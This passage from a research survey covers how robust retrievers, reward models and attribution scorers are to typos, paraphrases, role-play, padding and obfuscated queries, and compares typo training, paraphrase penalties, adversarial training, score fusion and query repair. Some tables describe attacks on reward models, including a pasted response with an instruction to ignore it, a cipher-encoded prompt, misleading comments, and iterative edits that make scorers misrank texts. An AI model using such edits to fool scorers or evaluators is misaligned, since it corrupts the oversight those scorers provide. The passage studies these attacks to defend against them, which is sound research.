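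The test was fairly easy because the same program made the errors for training and testing, so the new test questions contained the same kinds of error as the training questions. Some errors came from a fixed list of common misspellings, so the same misspelling could appear in both sets.

A later experiment included a harder test. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2024), in *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning*, used 40 misspelled versions of each question at once. For a question q with misspelled versions q₁ to q_K, the loss averages the earlier term over all the versions:

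$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{all}} = \frac{\ell(q,q_1) + \ell(q,q_2) + \dots + \ell(q,q_K)}{K}$$

where ℓ(q, q_k) is the InfoNCE term for one version, which is small when q is much closer to q_k than to other questions. They added losses of this kind to three existing training methods. The strongest of the three also trains the retriever to spread its scores over the candidate passages in the same way for a misspelled question as for the clean one.

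For the MS MARCO test, a program again made the errors. Retrievers were scored by mean reciprocal rank, which gives each query 1 divided by the rank of its first correct passage, or zero if none is in the top ten. On a scale from 0 to 100, errors lowered the standard retriever's score from 33.1 to 14.0. The best of the retrievers trained for robustness scored 26.1, recovering 63% of the loss. The other test set, DL-Typo, has 60 misspelled queries from real users. On these, the standard retriever's nDCG@10 was 67.7 with the spelling corrected and 26.4 without, and the best robustness-trained retriever reached 42.6, recovering 39% of the loss. The measures differ and 60 queries are few, but tests with program-made errors probably overstate how much this kind of training helps with real misspellings.

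The extra misspelled versions contribute little. In the strongest method, the new loss raised the score from 25.9 to 26.1 on program-generated misspellings and from 41.2 to 42.6 on real ones. The same method already reached 25.1 with a single misspelled version per question. Another of the three methods improved much more, from 14.0 to 21.3, but its original form did not use misspelled queries.

Better base models may have made typo training less important. In the search experiments, one misspelled word per query lowered the performance of three general-purpose retrievers built on large language models by only 6% to 12% on MS MARCO. Neither of the typo-training experiments tested role-play, padding or indirect questions.

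### Giving paraphrases similar scores

Reward models face a similar problem because they also score pairs of texts. Wu and colleagues applied 28 changes to the inputs of ten leading reward models from late 2024. Each model had to pick the better of two responses, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the range of accuracy across the models for four of the changes.

| Change | Before | After |
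|---|---|---|
| Keyboard slips in 30% of words | 75–92% | 66–90% |
| Better response pasted above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 71–95% | 44–87% |
| Prompt written in a letter-shift cipher, with the cipher explained | 71–95% | 28–86% |
| Comments calling the correct code "bad" and the wrong code "good" | 70–99% | 10–63% |

Accuracy below 50% means that the change reversed the model's preferences rather than just making them more random. The misleading comments were designed to do this, so that row is weak evidence about ordinary inputs. The cipher result is more informative because the cipher resembles obfuscation with the mapping supplied. It lowered one 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 92% to 28%, even though the two responses were still in plain English.

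To make a reward model steadier, Wu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase every response in the training data. For a prompt x, a response y with human score s, and its paraphrase ỹ, they minimized

$$\big(R(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

where R is the reward model's score and α was 10. If the model gives a response its human score of 4 but gives the paraphrase 3, the first term is zero and the second is 10. A model that gave every response the same score would also bring the second term to zero, so a heavy penalty can cost the model some of its ability to tell good responses from bad ones.

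The results suggest that this happened to some extent. The table shows accuracy before and after the changes.

| Type of prompt | Standard training | With the paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Harder chat | 70.6 → 54.1 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

On harder chat prompts, the penalty roughly halved the drop, from 16.6 points to 8.7. But more than half of that reduction came from the new model scoring 4.2 points lower on the original inputs, and the rest from it scoring 3.6 points higher on the changed ones. On safety prompts, the new model scored lower on both, even though its drop was smaller.

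Paraphrasing was the only one of the 28 changes in the training data, but the benefit carried over to the others. On harder chat prompts, training surprisingly helped more with the unseen changes than with paraphrasing. The drop from the unseen changes shrank from 17.1 to 8.9 points, while the drop from paraphrasing shrank only from 6.6 to 6.4. The penalty may have made the scores less sensitive in general, without making the model much better at recognizing equivalent texts.

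It's unclear how well this would work for attribution, where the prompt changes. Wu and colleagues paraphrased only the responses, because paraphrasing the prompts gave worse results in early trials.

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) took a different approach and tested it on their own reconstruction of the benchmark, with 23 of the changes. A language model lists the qualities that make an answer good, such as accuracy, and rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of them. The reward model trains to prefer the better version. It also trains on pairs of answers matched with an unrelated question and labelled "tie", because neither answers that question. The training did not explicitly include any of the test changes.

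| Training | Original inputs | Changed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.6 | 60.0 |
| RRM, an earlier method that adds responses to unrelated prompts | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Rewritten answers and ties | 85.2 | 67.9 |

The new method beats RRM by 3.2 points on changed inputs and by 2.6 points on the original ones, so it is a better reward model overall but only slightly more robust to the changes. Srivastava and colleagues also tried treating paraphrases as ties, but they caution that paraphrasing can accidentally change the content.

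Attribution already uses part of this recipe. ScoringModel, the learned scorer from the planted-document experiment, trains on anti-documents, which are much like answers made worse in one respect, but it has no equivalent of the ties.

### Adversarial training and what carries over

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, asked whether protection against one kind of change also protects against others. They trained dense retrievers, reward models and rerankers (which process a query and a passage together). They studied attackers who edit a passage or a response to give it an undeserved score. Their tests leave the queries unchanged, so the evidence about reworded queries is indirect.

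During training, a program makes an edited copy of each text, and the loss grows if the copy outscores the original:

$$\max\big(0,\; s_{\text{edited}} - s_{\text{original}}\big)^2$$

The edits were simple character and word changes, token swaps chosen using the model's gradients, or inserted text. For inserted copies of the query, the comparison was with the relevant passage instead. A paraphrase penalty like the one above and small shifts of the token vectors were also tried.

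In one test, a search program edited an irrelevant passage for up to 512 rounds until it ranked first, or a rejected response until it beat the chosen one. More robust models take more rounds to fool. In another test, a program inserted an unrelated sentence into a good text, which should never raise the text's score. Each table cell gives the average number of rounds of character and word edits, then the share of inserted sentences that raised the score.

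| Training | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63; 31.2% | 122; 21.1% | 98; 2.3% |
| Character and word edits | 161; 29.5% | 270; 23.0% | 256; 1.8% |
| Gradient-chosen swaps | 66; 30.2% | 202; 21.8% | 226; 2.0% |
| Inserted text | 64; 10.2% | 112; 0.2% | 163; 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 62; 29.6% | 114; 21.1% | 128; 2.2% |
| All except paraphrases | 163; 10.4% | 273; 0.3% | 276; 0.03% |

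Training on one kind of word change protected scorers fairly well against other kinds, but poorly against inserted text. Training on character and word edits even made the reranker slightly more vulnerable to inserted sentences. Training on inserted text improved resistance to edits only in the reward model.

The combined training had included every kind of change in the table, so a fairer test is word swaps proposed by a language model, which no training method used. These swaps took more rounds than before (44 instead of 34 for the retriever, 83 instead of 49 for the reward model), but they still succeeded in at least 92% of cases for all three types of model. The retriever and the reranker both gained nearly a point of accuracy on ordinary searches, while the reward model lost 0.4 points.

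Paraphrase training looks much weaker here than in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. Their test applied the same changes to every model, while a search keeps trying changes until one makes the model fail. Tamber and colleagues also tuned the strength of each method for the best results on clean data, which may have kept the paraphrase penalty too small to have much effect.

Role-play frames and padding add text to a query, whereas typing errors change its characters. If findings on passages also hold for queries, training a scorer on typing errors would do little to protect it against padding, and it would need training examples of both.

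### Adding a text retriever's score

On FakeWiki, Li and colleagues fused ScoringModel with MiniLM, the small dense retriever, by taking a weighted average of their scores. MiniLM scored the question and answer together. The table shows ScoringModel's Recall@10 on its own and the gain from fusion over the better of the two scorers.

| Query | ScoringModel alone | Gain from fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 77.2 | 2.7 |
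| Role-played | 62.5 | 9.5 |
| Padded with noise | 59.2 | 8.6 |
| Obfuscated | 44.4 | 5.5 |
| Indirect | 17.7 | 1.0 |

The average gain is 5.5 points. ScoringModel is the better component in 44 of the 45 combinations of language model and query type, so fusion should bring role-played queries to about 72 and padded ones to about 68.

Fusion helps most where the prompt still contains the question word for word, possibly because the two scorers use different texts. Once MiniLM's score is available, hidden states become the best input for ScoringModel on role-played, padded and obfuscated queries. The hidden states represent the response and MiniLM adds the question, so a wrong document has to resemble both to rank highly. Some of the gain may come from switching to hidden states rather than from fusion.

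ScoringModel was trained only on responses to clean questions, so the transformations were new to it. Li and colleagues chose the fusion weight on validation data, usually giving MiniLM between 35% and 55%, but do not specify whether the validation queries were clean or transformed. They also did not try the most obvious remedy, adding role-played, padded or obfuscated queries to ScoringModel's training, which would be the equivalent of training on misspellings.

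SteerFuse, the method without training, relies entirely on fusion, but it gains only 2.0 points over the better of its components. About 96% of the improvement comes from MiniLM, which usually receives at least three quarters of the weight. The exception is obfuscation, where the activation score contributes about 7.5 points. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that evidence from inside the model helps most when the wording is distorted.

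A simpler change would have helped more. On the five language models whose baselines look sound, these are the average scores for obfuscated queries:

| Scorer | Recall@10 |
|---|---|
| MiniLM (QA) | 15.8 |
| SteerFuse | 25.3 |
| MiniLM (answer-only) | 43.4 |

Leaving out the scrambled question improves results almost three times as much as adding the activation score does. Answer-only MiniLM would therefore be a natural choice to fuse with either method under obfuscation, but Li and colleagues fused them only with the question-and-answer version. SteerFuse also benefited from a separate weight for each type of query, so its tuning involved the test transformations.

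The method of combining the scores matters more than Li and colleagues suggest. Z-score fusion and reciprocal rank fusion give nearly the same recall at ten documents (78.3 and 77.8 on TinyLlama's clean questions). But z-score fusion puts a correct source first for 58.3% of those questions, and reciprocal rank fusion for only 39.3%. Reciprocal rank fusion uses only a document's rank and ignores how far its score is ahead of the others. With equal weights and the usual constant of 60, a document that is first by a wide margin in the text ranking but 40th by activation gets 1/61 + 1/100 = 0.026, less than the 2/65 = 0.031 for a document that is fifth on both lists. An auditor who reads only the first result should prefer z-score fusion.

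### Restoring the question before scoring

An auditor who has the prompt can also repair it instead of changing the scorer. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas tested each DL-Typo query both as the user typed it and with a manual correction, which shows how much such repair could help.

| Retriever | Misspelled | Corrected by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 26.4 | 67.7 |
| Best training on misspellings | 42.6 | 68.7 |

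Correction gains 41 points, compared with 16 for training, and requires no examples of errors during training. But a person made these corrections, so 41 points is roughly the most that an automatic corrector could gain.

A spelling checker might leave an unusual name such as "Elory" unchanged, or replace it with the closest real place name, which would point the retriever to the wrong document with no sign of an error. Deleting the doubtful word would not solve this, since Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas found that deletion works only when the word is unimportant.

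Some of the FakeWiki transformations would be easier for an auditor to undo than others. Role-play and padding leave the question intact, so the auditor only has to remove the text around it. Doing so could recover most of the 17 or 18 points that question-and-answer MiniLM lost, since the answer-only scores held up under both transformations. Obfuscation is just as easy to reverse if the auditor has the mapping, and close to impossible otherwise. Li and colleagues did not test any of these reversals.

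An indirect question has no original wording to extract, so a language model would have to guess what the user meant. There is some reason for caution, because the machine-made rewrites in the search experiments sometimes garbled a name or replaced a technical term. The programs that produced them were not trying to restore a question, but such errors would be just as damaging here.

Even restoring the query perfectly could give a misleading result. If the model's reply to the riddle about the keeper never names the glassmaker, a question-and-answer scorer given the plain question would probably still find the Port Ellory article, which counts as a hit on FakeWiki. That article contains the answer, but it would not be a source for anything the model said.

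For influence attribution, replacing the prompt with a plain question changes what the scorer estimates. The gradient would reflect how training affected the probability of the response given the plain question, not the one the model received.
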